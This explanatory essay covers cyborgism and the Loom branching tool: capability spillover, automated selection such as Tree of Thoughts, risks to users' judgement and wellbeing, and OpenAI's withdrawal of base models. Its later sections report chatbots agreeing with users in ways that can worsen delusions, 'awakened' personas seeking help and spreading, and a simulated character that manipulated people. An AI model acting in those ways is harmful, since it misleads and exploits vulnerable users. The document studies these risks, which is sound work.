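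The essay also gives reasons to doubt this. Some alignment research, such as the study of mechanisms inside neural networks, is already experimental, and the rest may become more so as the field matures. Capabilities researchers have made progress without much understanding of why their methods work, so they might benefit a lot from thinking more clearly. Dupuis and janus therefore expected most tools to help both fields, though they wanted to look for exceptions.

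The effect on each field depends on what share of its researchers use the tool. In an invented example, there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, and a tool makes each user 30% more productive. If 100 people in each field use it, alignment research speeds up by 3% and capabilities research by 0.06%. If 5,000 capabilities researchers use it, both fields speed up by 3%, and the tool no longer favors alignment research. This shows why Dupuis and janus cared about keeping the tools within the alignment community.

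Dupuis and janus proposed some mild barriers, such as giving no public demonstrations and avoiding tools that work right out of the box. If those failed, developers could keep much of the code closed and restrict access, or abandon the project. They admitted that such barriers would probably work less well the more the tools sped up research. More people would bother to copy a tool that doubled a researcher's output than one that saved an hour a week.

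### The missile that steers itself

The essay uses a missile to explain the link between usefulness and agency. A designer can make the missile more accurate by improving its shape or allowing finer adjustments to the launch angle. Neither change can correct for wind or vibration after launch. An onboard computer can correct for them by steering towards the target, but then the missile is pursuing a goal. Each further improvement of this kind makes it less like a tool and more like an agent.

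Dupuis and janus thought a tool could become more useful without becoming more like an agent, as Wikipedia would if it were more accurate. They wanted to find similar improvements for language models but thought this was hard, because most ways of making a model more useful involve having it do something a person used to do.

A clearer display of the branches in Loom is like a better-shaped missile, since the user still decides where the text goes. A program that keeps rejecting continuations until the text reaches a stated conclusion is more like the missile's onboard computer. The same model could write the continuations in both cases, so a base model's lack of goals offers limited reassurance once the software around it selects text for a purpose.

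### Keeping the tools private or sharing them

The developers kept newer versions of Loom private in 2023, though anyone could ask for access by direct message. They gave no reason, so this is not evidence that they were following the essay's safety advice. Keeping those versions private did little to stop the method from spreading. The old Python version stayed public, and socketteer's repository for it eventually collected 1,347 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Obsidian plugin appeared less than three months after the essay. Other programmers could write their own version, as mdegans (2024) did in *weave multiversal writing tool*.

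*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* argues for sharing such tools. Its main concern is that a poor interface hides what a model can do, so public discussion of AI's dangers falls behind the real situation. The post calls the gap "discourse lag" and gives a rough formula, which can be written as

$$L = C\,(a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{current}})$$

Here C is the model's capability, and the two values of a are how much the best possible interface and the current one amplify it. If C is 10 and the values are 3 and 1.5, the lag is 15. Doubling the model's capability without improving the interface doubles the lag to 30. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula only illustrates the reasoning. Open tools would show people what existing models can do while there is still time to respond with policy, funding and new institutions. The post adds that capabilities researchers mainly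 need coding tools, which they already have.

The writer showed an earlier draft to the chat model Claude, and the post quotes its objections. These include that researchers who see a powerful demonstration might decide to build something more powerful, and that many people who already believe in the danger work on capabilities anyway. The writer could not find a good answer to these objections.

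Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. Leake thought that people inspired to build powerful AI would probably do more damage than newly frightened people could prevent, since one successful builder might be enough to kill everyone. The writer replied that the hidden capability would come out eventually, possibly all at once and before anyone had prepared for it. Leake agreed that it would come out but wanted to delay it to give researchers more time to solve alignment.

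The writer then conceded that experiments with good tools can lead to unexpected advances in AI. As an example, the writer traced o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, to users who had discovered step-by-step prompting about four years earlier. The writer also came to think that a tool should be released only if it *overwhelmingly* favours alignment.

A niche writing program seems unlikely to noticeably change what people believe about AI, though both sides assume a cyborg tool would. Leake's biggest criticism of OpenAI was that it turned its models into a popular product and set off a public frenzy. A public version of Loom would have added very little to that frenzy.

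### Turning choices into training data

Dupuis and janus wrote that even if people do all the steering, it will always be tempting to collect data about how they do it and automate the job. A Loom tree is well suited to this because every time a user picks one of eight continuations, the tree records seven pairs of a preferred text and a rejected one. Twenty such choices give 140 pairs, in much the same form as the pairs of better and worse replies that developers use in post-training.

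In the essay, janus wanted to adapt models to individual users, and also to collect human feedback during everyday work and train on it. The essay warns that making a model more useful in this way could turn into ordinary capabilities research if people did it carelessly.

One project set out to do what the essay describes as a risk. JD-P's *MiniHF* describes software for branching and choosing among a local model's continuations. In the documentation, JD-P cites Loom and argues that choosing by hand is so tiring that users will always want to "distill their judgment into a reward model", which scores texts in their place. A search program called Weave then uses the scores to decide which branches to extend.

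In early versions, users had to rate many outputs before the reward model could steer the text usefully, so the developers switched to asking an existing model a yes-or-no question about each continuation. The documented version could not yet train this judge on the user's own data. The software can also train the writing model on the automatic judgements, but if the training runs too long, the model ends up writing only "yes".

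### How programs took over the choosing

Larger research groups automated selection without needing records from people like janus. The table compares a Loom user's work with three automated methods.

| Step | Loom user | Tree of Thoughts | Best-of-n with a learned judge | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Model writes several continuations | Model proposes several next steps | Model writes n complete answers | Model writes many attempts |
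| Judge | Person reads them | Model rates each step | Reward model scores each answer | Software checks the final answers |
| Prune | Person rejects the weak ones | Program keeps the highest rated | Program keeps the top answer | Training makes failed attempts less likely |
| Extend | Person edits and continues | Program continues from each survivor | No further step | The changed model tries again |

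Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested their method on the Game of 24. The player has to combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search can go like this:

1. The program asks GPT-4 for possible first steps. One proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. It asks GPT-4 three times whether each set of remaining numbers can reach 24. The possible ratings are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
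3. It keeps the five most promising sets and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the process from those five. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with written-out steps | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 attempts | 9% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 attempts | 49% |
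| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one branch | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five branches | 74% |

About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first step. Checking early avoids spending effort on them, and janus chose paragraph by paragraph for the same reason. However, the search takes a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that the search visited around 70 nodes per puzzle and used the model four times for each node, or about 280 times per puzzle.

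The method also depends on a capable model. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, it solved only 19% of the puzzles. A chat model produced both the proposals and the ratings, so automated branching did not need the wide range of outputs a base model gives. For short steps, Yao and colleagues asked for several proposals in one reply, which helped avoid duplicates.

The automatic judge performed less well on language. In a crossword test, it sometimes abandoned correct branches because it did not recognise rare words, such as the obsolete "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". The search solved four of the 20 crosswords, and would have solved seven if the program had always submitted the best grid it had reached.

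In a creative writing test, the program generated five plans, had GPT-4 vote for one, and then did the same with five passages based on that plan. Some of the researchers compared the results with passages from ordinary prompting, without knowing which method had produced which. They found the program's passage more coherent in 41 of 100 pairs, the ordinary one in 21, and the two similar in 38. But repeatedly asking GPT-4 to revise a single draft earned an average coherence score of 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the program's 7.56. In this test, where the program had no right answer to check against, choosing among versions had no clear advantage over revision.

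A judge can also learn from results. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) trained networks to guide the search on 1,225 Game of 24 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for anything else. The rules of the game determined the rewards, so nobody had to choose between branches.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning trains the results of selection into the model, so it needs fewer attempts to reach answers that its base model could often already find. The similarity to a Loom tree is especially clear in *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where training compares branches that start from the same partial solution. In a simplified case, one branch leads to the right answer 75% of the time and its only sibling 25%. Their average is 50%, so training makes the first branch more likely and the second less likely.

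Developers have also trained models to do the branching. *TSLM* (2026) teaches a model to write several possible next steps together, taking into account the options it has already written so that each new one is different. Search can also make agents better at acting, as well as at solving puzzles. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, a program explored several courses of action on websites before choosing one, which raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on one benchmark from about 19% to 26.4%.

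These results support the warning about agency better than the warning about users' data. Automated selection made models more useful by taking over decisions that a person would make in Loom. Reinforcement learning also rewards text for the outcomes it leads to, which base-model training does not do. But the methods did not depend on anyone's Loom sessions, and most of the judgements came from other models or from checkable answers.

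### Whether these methods came from Loom

There is no evidence that Tree of Thoughts or the later methods drew on Loom or its users. Yao and colleagues trace their idea to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree. They also discuss the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. They cite nothing by janus or about Loom, not even the 2021 workshop paper in which Reynolds and McDonell described automatic branching. Some of them may still have seen Loom, but the older research is enough to explain the method.

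MiniHF openly builds on Loom but does not connect Loom to Tree of Thoughts. According to JD-P's documentation, Weave works similarly to Tree of Thoughts, but its designers had not read that paper when they created it, and many people suddenly seemed to be having the same ideas.

GPT-3's early users more plausibly influenced step-by-step prompting. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell proposed a general phrase for prompting models this way. A year later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported large gains from "Let's think step by step". Researchers still cite Reynolds and McDonell's paper, for example in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). But *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces chain-of-thought prompting to academic work on arithmetic from 2017 and 2021. Reasoning models such as o1 therefore had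 other sources and would probably have appeared without the users' discovery.

The technique took two years to become widely known, which also suggests that such discoveries spread slowly. If the large laboratories had been watching these users closely, they could have adopted it much sooner.

### How large the spillover could be

The community around these tools is small. LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* is a stub with a short list of posts, and the Obsidian plugin has only a few thousand downloads. If 1,000 people, a generous estimate, each made ten texts with 20 choices per text, they would record 200,000 choices. A program running Tree of Thoughts makes about 210 ratings per puzzle, so it could make as many judgements in roughly 950 puzzles. Companies that want human judgements can pay people to rate outputs, as OpenAI was already doing before *Cyborgism* appeared.

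Counting judgements doesn't measure their quality. Software can't check whether a new definition captures what researchers mean by "deception". A detailed record of good alignment researchers choosing between such definitions would be scarce, and a laboratory trying to automate research might want it badly. The danger from users' data would therefore be greatest if cyborgism worked well on conceptual problems. A team could reduce this danger by keeping its trees private and not training on them, but would have to give up the personalised models that the essay proposed.

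Up to December 2026, the tools probably contributed very little to capabilities research compared with the laboratories' own research. Few people used the tools, and the main ways of automating selection came from other work. The small number of users also limits how much the tools could have helped alignment research.

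## Epistemic and psychological risks to the person steering

Someone who steers a base model by hand reads a great deal of generated text and decides, a paragraph at a time, what to keep. This can distort the person's judgement, because selection makes the text agree with its reader more often than the model's unselected output would. Controlled experiments on writing assistants give some idea of how large this distortion is. Steering can also affect the person's mood, sleep and sense of which thoughts are their own, though the evidence for this is mostly users' own accounts.

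### Invented facts in a confident voice

A base model produces real and invented references in the same tone. If a research note contains the words "A 2019 survey of 400 engineers found that", the model will probably continue with a percentage, whether or not anyone carried out such a survey. Developers can train a chat model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. A base model will write that only where the author of such a document probably would, and authors seldom start a sentence like this one without knowing the figure.

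Users often want the model to invent things. In *Cyborgism*, janus reports that most of these uses deliberately exploit hallucination, the generation of plausible but unfounded detail, because each branch then offers a different situation to explore. This becomes a problem when a researcher copies an invented detail from a story into their notes.

Branching provides a partial check on a percentage the model states. If eight continuations give eight different percentages, the figure is clearly a guess. If all eight agree, the model may have learned the figure from a reliable source or from a mistake that many people repeat.

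### How selection manufactures agreement

Suppose that one continuation in ten supports a view the researcher already holds. The chance that a batch of n continuations contains at least one supporter is

$$1-0.9^n$$

If one continuation in 10 supports a view, the chance that at least one continuation in a batch will support it is 57% for a batch of 8 and 88% for a batch of 20. janus sometimes generates more than 100 continuations before choosing, and a batch of 100 would include support for a view found in only one continuation in 100 about 63% of the time.

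Finding a continuation that supports the view should therefore change the researcher's mind less as the batch grows. Suppose 20% of continuations support the view if it is true and 10% if it is false. The researcher starts out undecided and notices only whether at least one continuation supports the view.

| Continuations read | Chance of a supporter if the view is false | Chance if it is true | Justified confidence after finding one |
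|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 53% |

When a researcher generates 20 continuations, finding one that supports their idea is almost no evidence for it. The number of continuations that support the idea would be better evidence, but the finished text includes only the one the researcher kept.

When a researcher keeps a passage that supports their view, it becomes part of the prompt and makes further support more likely. In an invented example, the share of supporting continuations rises from 10% to 30% after the researcher keeps one, and to 50% after two. If the researcher generates eight continuations at a time, the chance that at least one is supportive rises from 57% to 94% and then to more than 99%. A researcher who picks a supporting continuation whenever one appears has a 53% chance of getting three in a row, compared with 1.5% without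 selection. The result reads like a sustained argument by someone else, although it is mostly due to the researcher's preference.

Selection can have this effect without being deliberate, because a person preoccupied with a question will tend to keep the continuations that mention it. During janus's early sessions, the stories' "questions and revelations" filled janus's mind even away from the computer. The stories were increasingly about the machine itself, and their characters kept working out that they were in a simulation. For a while janus suspected that the model was learning from the sessions. It was not, and janus later attributed the change to choices that had been bringing the text closer to janus's own thinking.

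A large tree also makes coincidences likely. janus's largest has about 10,000 pages. There was a running joke that GPT had already suggested every idea a collaborator proposed, but such matches are less surprising with that much text to remember. To judge whether they were more than coincidence, someone would also have to count the suggestions that nobody found a use for.

### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

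A model can also shift a writer's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with an assistant that favoured social media, or with one that opposed it. The assistant began to display a continuation about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, and the writer could accept it word by word.

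The model was text-davinci-002, an instruct model rather than a base model. The researchers put a hidden instruction before the writer's text telling the model which side to argue. In early trials, when people argued strongly for the other side, the continuations supported that side too, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's last sentence.

Independent judges rated each sentence of the replies. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side the assistant favored. Haste explains part of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still significant among those who took four to six minutes, and people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

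The writers' stated opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On average, users of the favourable assistant were 0.22 standard deviations more positive than the control group, and users of the critical assistant were 0.19 standard deviations more negative. These shifts are small, but the task took only about six minutes.

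Only 10% of writers found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people (details in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in education while an assistant based on GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in its favour. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the information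 alone can't account for the shift.

The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, so the researchers could measure how each person's views changed. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with GPT-4. Their views again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

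The experiments do not show why people's opinions shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to remember. The experiments also do not show whether the shift lasts or whether repeated use adds to it.

### From having ideas to judging them

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived while the writers were still working out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one recalled. The writers began to consider whether they agreed with the suggestions instead of forming their own views.

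Writers readily accepted points that they agreed with but would not have raised themselves, and then added their own experiences in support. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others read the suggestions carefully for the first few sentences but later accepted them without reading to the end. Even rejected suggestions influenced some writers, who stayed on the assistant's subject to argue against its view. Yet the writers felt in control because they could always refuse or edit the text.

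Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would cover it by 3.97. If 20% of writers would have mentioned addiction without a suggestion, about 50% would mention it after seeing one. When they counted only words the writers typed themselves, the factor was 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

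These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence because it continued whatever the writer had typed. Someone who had already begun to discuss addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, though this comparison does not measure the effect of a single suggestion.

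A Loom user works almost entirely in this reactive way, because the method consists of reading and judging continuations. These are also longer than the suggestions in most of these experiments. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in suggested text, cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions especially strongly. Researchers exploring an open question may be easier to influence than people with settled views, since they are looking for something to believe.

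A base model may well give a different result. The assistants had hidden instructions to argue one side, and without the second instruction the continuations tended to follow the writer. A base model without such instructions should push less consistently in one direction and echo its user more. It is therefore less likely to persuade users of something new and more likely to reinforce what they already believe. It could still persuade them, because its training text has biases, and these are harder to notice than a hidden instruction.

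### Losing the boundary between thought and text

When *Cyborgism* appeared, a reader called Flipnash posted a warning from experience. Flipnash had built a similar branching system with git, a version-control program. After enough use, Flipnash felt no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing a video game controller. This immersion meant that a character's words could hurt, and characters "will say anything with non-zero probability". Flipnash also described losing sleep, which made the experience worse.

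Flipnash also warned about despairing text, which a base model is likely to continue with more despair, and which it isn't trained to answer with comfort. The danger is greater when users write about themselves. A chat model answers a gloomy diary entry as a separate speaker, but a base model continues the entry in the first person, so the next hopeless sentence appears in the user's own voice. Flipnash advised steering such text towards solutions and leaving the branch if that failed.

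A simulated scene can distress users even when it is not about them. One person who experimented with GPT-3 in 2020 simulated an interview and asked increasingly ridiculous questions for fun. The interviewee had a breakdown and started screaming. The user felt the first symptoms of an anxiety attack and wondered whether they had been torturing a sentient being. They calmed the character by writing that the interview had been a television prank, and then felt calmer themselves.

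Other users welcomed the loss of the boundary between their own thoughts and the AI's. One who had used only AI Dungeon felt "more myself" when combining the two. janus knew the state Flipnash described and had designed interfaces to encourage it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. Cyborgism aims for this close integration, so its developers cannot treat the immersion simply as a fault to remove. The immersion also makes it harder for users to judge who is in control, because those who cannot tell their own thoughts from the AI's cannot report which guided the work.

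janus accepted that simulators can be addictive for people who want to escape the real world, and thought that only psychologically resilient people should do this work. janus expected most of those who cared about alignment to stay productive, partly because the experience was disturbing as well as fun and kept reminding them why the problem mattered. Caring about alignment could also add to the strain. Flipnash mentioned losing sleep under "the weight of the world", and janus agreed that the work would become more stressful as models improved.

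### Whether branches break the illusion

janus also argued that seeing several continuations at once offers some protection. Different branches can give the same character a different sex, or show that a remark was a lie in one version and sincere in another. In life, such facts would already have been settled before anyone discovered them. Seeing them change from branch to branch reminds the user that the text has no hidden person behind it, and janus reported being less affected by GPT's words than by the same words from a human.

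This is one experienced user's testimony, and no experiment has compared attachment between people who see one continuation and people who see eight. janus's own account also limits the claim, because things that felt true still had an effect, and janus described intense emotions towards simulated characters, including feeling better understood by some of them than by almost any human.

A LessWrong post from January 2023 is a partial counterexample. Its writer, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years, had dismissed language models as "stupid autocompletes". The engineer then used a one-sentence prompt on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to create an ideal girlfriend called Charlotte. After several days of long conversations, the engineer felt in love with Charlotte and guilty about keeping her imprisoned, and planned to build a model with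 a better memory and train it on their conversations.

The engineer often regenerated Charlotte's replies, but stayed attached to her even when the versions were inconsistent, reasoning that a person would also say different things after a sneeze or a sudden noise. The engineer told Charlotte what she had said in other versions, and she accepted it. janus replied that a new branch could change Charlotte's whole past, which a noise could not do to a person. The engineer answered that one could still love someone confused about their past.

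Choosing among replies seems to have strengthened the attachment. The engineer skipped replies that made no sense and kept the witty ones, so the Charlotte in the conversation was more coherent than the model's average output. Minor variations in her replies had not ended the attachment. It ended when the engineer restarted the conversation from the original prompt and met a Charlotte with a different personality, who cheerfully explained how she manipulated people.

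The engineer had recently gone through a breakup and a bad year at work, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a tree of continuations. But the account shows that technical knowledge and a regenerate button are not reliable protection.

### Chatbots, awakened personas and delusions

Chat models present one stable character, and training on people's ratings can make that character agreeable. Base models have neither trait by default. In 2025, people began to report chatbots that seemed to have awakened as conscious beings and asked their users for help. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects examples, including manifestos, campaigns for AI rights and texts for recreating a persona elsewhere. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, describes these "Spiral Personas" as characters that spread between users and models.

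In discussion with readers, Lopez reported recording 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic roleplay did not seem to matter. But the cases came from people who chose to post publicly, and there was no comparison group, so they can't show how common the problem is or what causes it.

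Readers also questioned the word "parasitic". One suggested that many of these users believed they were helping a suffering being, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. Another saw no support for the claim that most cases were harmful.

One reader described having an episode that lasted from April until about late June, with grandiose delusions, little appetite, great energy and a sense that the AI was directly connected to the reader's brain. The reader believed this was a new kind of mental state. Someone else replied that it was textbook mania and urged the reader to see a psychologist. The reader had been short of sleep because of work, and the lack of sleep could have been a cause of the episode, a result, or both.

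One explanation in the medical literature for how chatbots could make delusions worse is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users. A chatbot that repeats a false belief can make it seem as if someone else has confirmed it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that mention sycophancy. It also cites an argument by Dohnány and colleagues that a user's conviction can draw more agreement from the chatbot, which then strengthens the conviction. The number of articles does not show how often this happens, and much of this literature describes what chatbots *may* do. The literature also does not establish how many of the people affected were already becoming ill when they turned to a chatbot.

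None of this measures the risk of using a base model. Base models are not trained to please users, and a character lasts only as long as the text supports it. However, the same loop can form without sycophancy. If a document treats a delusion as true, the model is likely to continue it the same way, and a user who picks the most convincing of eight continuations supplies the agreement that a sycophantic model would have provided. Loom also lets the user save a favourite character and return to it at exactly the same point. Few people use base models this way, so an absence of published cases would be weak evidence about the risk to each user.

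### Safeguards and whether they work

Researchers have put only one of the safeguards below, warnings about bias, to a controlled test of whether it protects people's opinions.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users about bias before or after writing | Unnoticed changes of opinion | Tested with biased autocomplete, and neither kind of warning reduced the shift |
| Write down one's own view and reasons first | Starting from the model's ideas | Untested in this form |
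| Count the continuations on each side | Manufactured agreement | Untested, though it recovers information that selection discards |
| Show several continuations at once | Accepting the first one; seeing a person behind the text | Untested; janus reports a benefit, and the Charlotte account is mixed |
| Check facts outside the model | Invented details | Works when a reliable source exists, which is less often true of conceptual questions |
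| Set a stopping time, protect sleep and leave despairing branches | Immersion and distress | Advice from users, untested |
| Accept only psychologically resilient users | Escapism and distress | janus's proposal, untested |

The failure of the warnings matters for expert users, who may assume that understanding a model protects them from its influence. Participants in the experiment had only minutes of practice, while janus had hundreds of hours, so experience might still help. But most participants who changed their minds did not notice, and an expert would feel equally confident of being unaffected whether or not that was true.

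The interviews give a reason to set out an argument before opening Loom, since people often turned to the suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. But the writer who had planned to discuss the benefits of social media still accepted criticisms of it, and in the second autocomplete experiment people's opinions shifted even though they had recorded them weeks earlier. Neither result rules out this safeguard, because making a rough plan or answering a survey question is much less demanding than setting out an argument just beforehand.

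Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text. But if a researcher using Loom generates eight alternatives from one prompt, they may all share the same slant, because the prompt already contains the researcher's earlier choices. A stricter check would be to write a second opening in which an equally competent author argues the opposite, and generate the same number of continuations from each opening. A colleague who doesn't know which side the researcher favours would then compare the best continuations from each.

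## How AI companies withdrew access to base models

In the early years, Loom usually relied on models that ran on OpenAI's servers. Developers use such a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests, and they lose access when the company stops running the model. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI retired the base models it had offered to the public. It gave only selected researchers access to its much stronger GPT-4 base model.

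### OpenAI's shutdowns

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, and davinci was the largest of its four GPT-3 base models. A later model, code-davinci-002, belonged to Codex, a group of programming models. OpenAI trained it largely on code, did not train it to follow instructions, and listed it among its base models. A participant in a thread started by the Twitter user jkronand (2023) called it the best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models for many tasks in both ordinary language and code.

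The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's record of retired models.

| Base model | Notice | Shutdown date | Replacement OpenAI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model |
| davinci, curie, babbage, ada | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | davinci-002 and babbage-002, base models |
| davinci-002, babbage-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.4 mini, chat models |

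OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice that it would withdraw the model. After they protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked it and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had to apply, and AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised the process as opaque. OpenAI did not make clear who counted as a researcher, and it offered access only "for a limited period of time".

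The model was still running more than two months after its official shutdown: OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June. *Deprecations* lists the model a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, which may be when research access ended. In the meantime, some people without approval could use it through others. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply for this indirect access.

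In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would withdraw the original GPT-3 models. It also said it had no plans to publicly release new models through the older completions API, which continues a given text.

One model, davinci-002, replaced both davinci and the smaller curie. It cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth of davinci's price, and accepted 16,384 tokens, eight times GPT-3's limit. Microsoft's *davinci-002* describes it as a smaller, faster model, used mainly for fine-tuning. Loom users therefore got cheaper branches and longer prompts, but probably not a substitute for code-davinci-002, which OpenAI's January 2024 entry recommends replacing with an instruct model.

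The 2026 shutdown appears to have gone ahead as planned. In August, *Deprecations* still listed davinci-002 and babbage-002 for removal on 28 September. By 18 November, OpenAI had dropped both from its list of upcoming shutdowns, without explicitly confirming there that it had switched them off. *OpenAI API models*, a page on the independent tracker endoflife.date, gives 28 September as their end date. Microsoft had already retired both from its own cloud service on 27 January 2025.

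### Research access to GPT-4's base model

janus was among the few people who could use GPT-4's base model, and described it in the LessWrong discussion *Impressions from base-GPT-4*. Earlier base models had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects. With this one, four continuations of 100 tokens were almost always enough to find one worth extending, and often all four were correct and insightful. janus considered it definitely useful for alignment research at an early, conceptual stage, and thought that having it in 2020 instead of GPT-3 would have made a large difference.

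GPT-4's base model was also harder to steer. With earlier base models, janus could nearly always reach a chosen outcome just by choosing among continuations. GPT-4's base model sometimes kept following one interpretation of the document even after janus added text that pointed to another. If the text contained unexplained contradictions, the model might end it abruptly, whereas code-davinci-002 would have turned them into a surreal story. *Cyborgism* had predicted that the method would become more useful as models improved. According to janus, the continuations did get much better, but choosing among them gave the user less control.

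These impressions came from only two deep, open-ended sessions. janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the outputs, so other researchers could not examine them.

### Research and workflows that ended

AI Snake Oil found 96 computer science preprints from after August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. This is a rough measure of how much research the withdrawal affected, since it leaves out papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract and may include some that only discussed it. Without the original model, a researcher who fails to reproduce a result cannot tell whether the paper was wrong or the newer model behaves differently.

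jkronand had nearly finished a tutorial that combined recent prompting methods to get high scores on a set of school mathematics problems. All of it ran on code-davinci-002. jkronand thought the instruct model text-davinci-003 was probably a close replacement, but comparing prompting techniques fairly requires a model that stays the same.

The January 2024 shutdown made experiments with the original davinci impossible to repeat exactly, including the CoAuthor sessions and the essay experiment that used the same editor. OpenAI automatically redirected requests for "davinci" to davinci-002, so an old program might keep running and produce different results without an error message.

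When a company withdrew a model, people who worked as janus did also lost the benefit of their practice with it. janus credited code-davinci-002 with helping to develop many original ideas. A saved Loom tree preserves every continuation, but once the model is gone, nobody can use it to generate new ones from an abandoned branch. A different model can continue the text, but the user has to learn how it tends to write.

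### What Anthropic and Google have offered

Anthropic has given selected researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it began selling the model, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It also gives safety researchers free API credits through a programme that excludes nonpublic and experimental models. This seems to rule out Claude's base models, although Anthropic does not name them. Anthropic's staff can compare a chat model with its base model, as they did in the coin-toss test, but outsiders cannot repeat that comparison on Claude.

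Google has similarly restricted access to its large commercial models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, describe PaLM 2, like GPT-4, as available only through APIs and chatbots. Google does not appear to have advertised a research programme for the base versions of PaLM 2 or its successor, Gemini, though it publishes the weights of some smaller models.

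In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise may not cover every base model, because one that Anthropic never released would qualify only if its staff used it heavily enough.

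Before anyone can use a model whose weights have been stored, somebody has to load the weights onto suitable chips, run compatible software and let users send requests. Participants in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* discussed packing a model and its software into a container that would need little maintenance. One replied that companies replace their chips every few years, and that old software often breaks or runs very inefficiently on the new ones. Security flaws would also need fixing. Preserving the weights keeps later access possible, but doesn't let researchers use the model now.

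Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that companies should avoid retiring language models because retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. In the web version of the essay, Anima Labs, where both work, counts a model as deprecated once the general public can no longer buy private use of it, even if its weights are kept in storage.

### Stated and inferred reasons

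OpenAI said in July 2023 that it was withdrawing its base models to make better use of its computing capacity and concentrate on chat, which made up 97% of GPT use on its API. Base models accounted for less than 3%, since the remainder also included instruct models such as text-davinci-003. OpenAI also argued that chat formatting reduces prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides a developer's instructions, by keeping the two separate.

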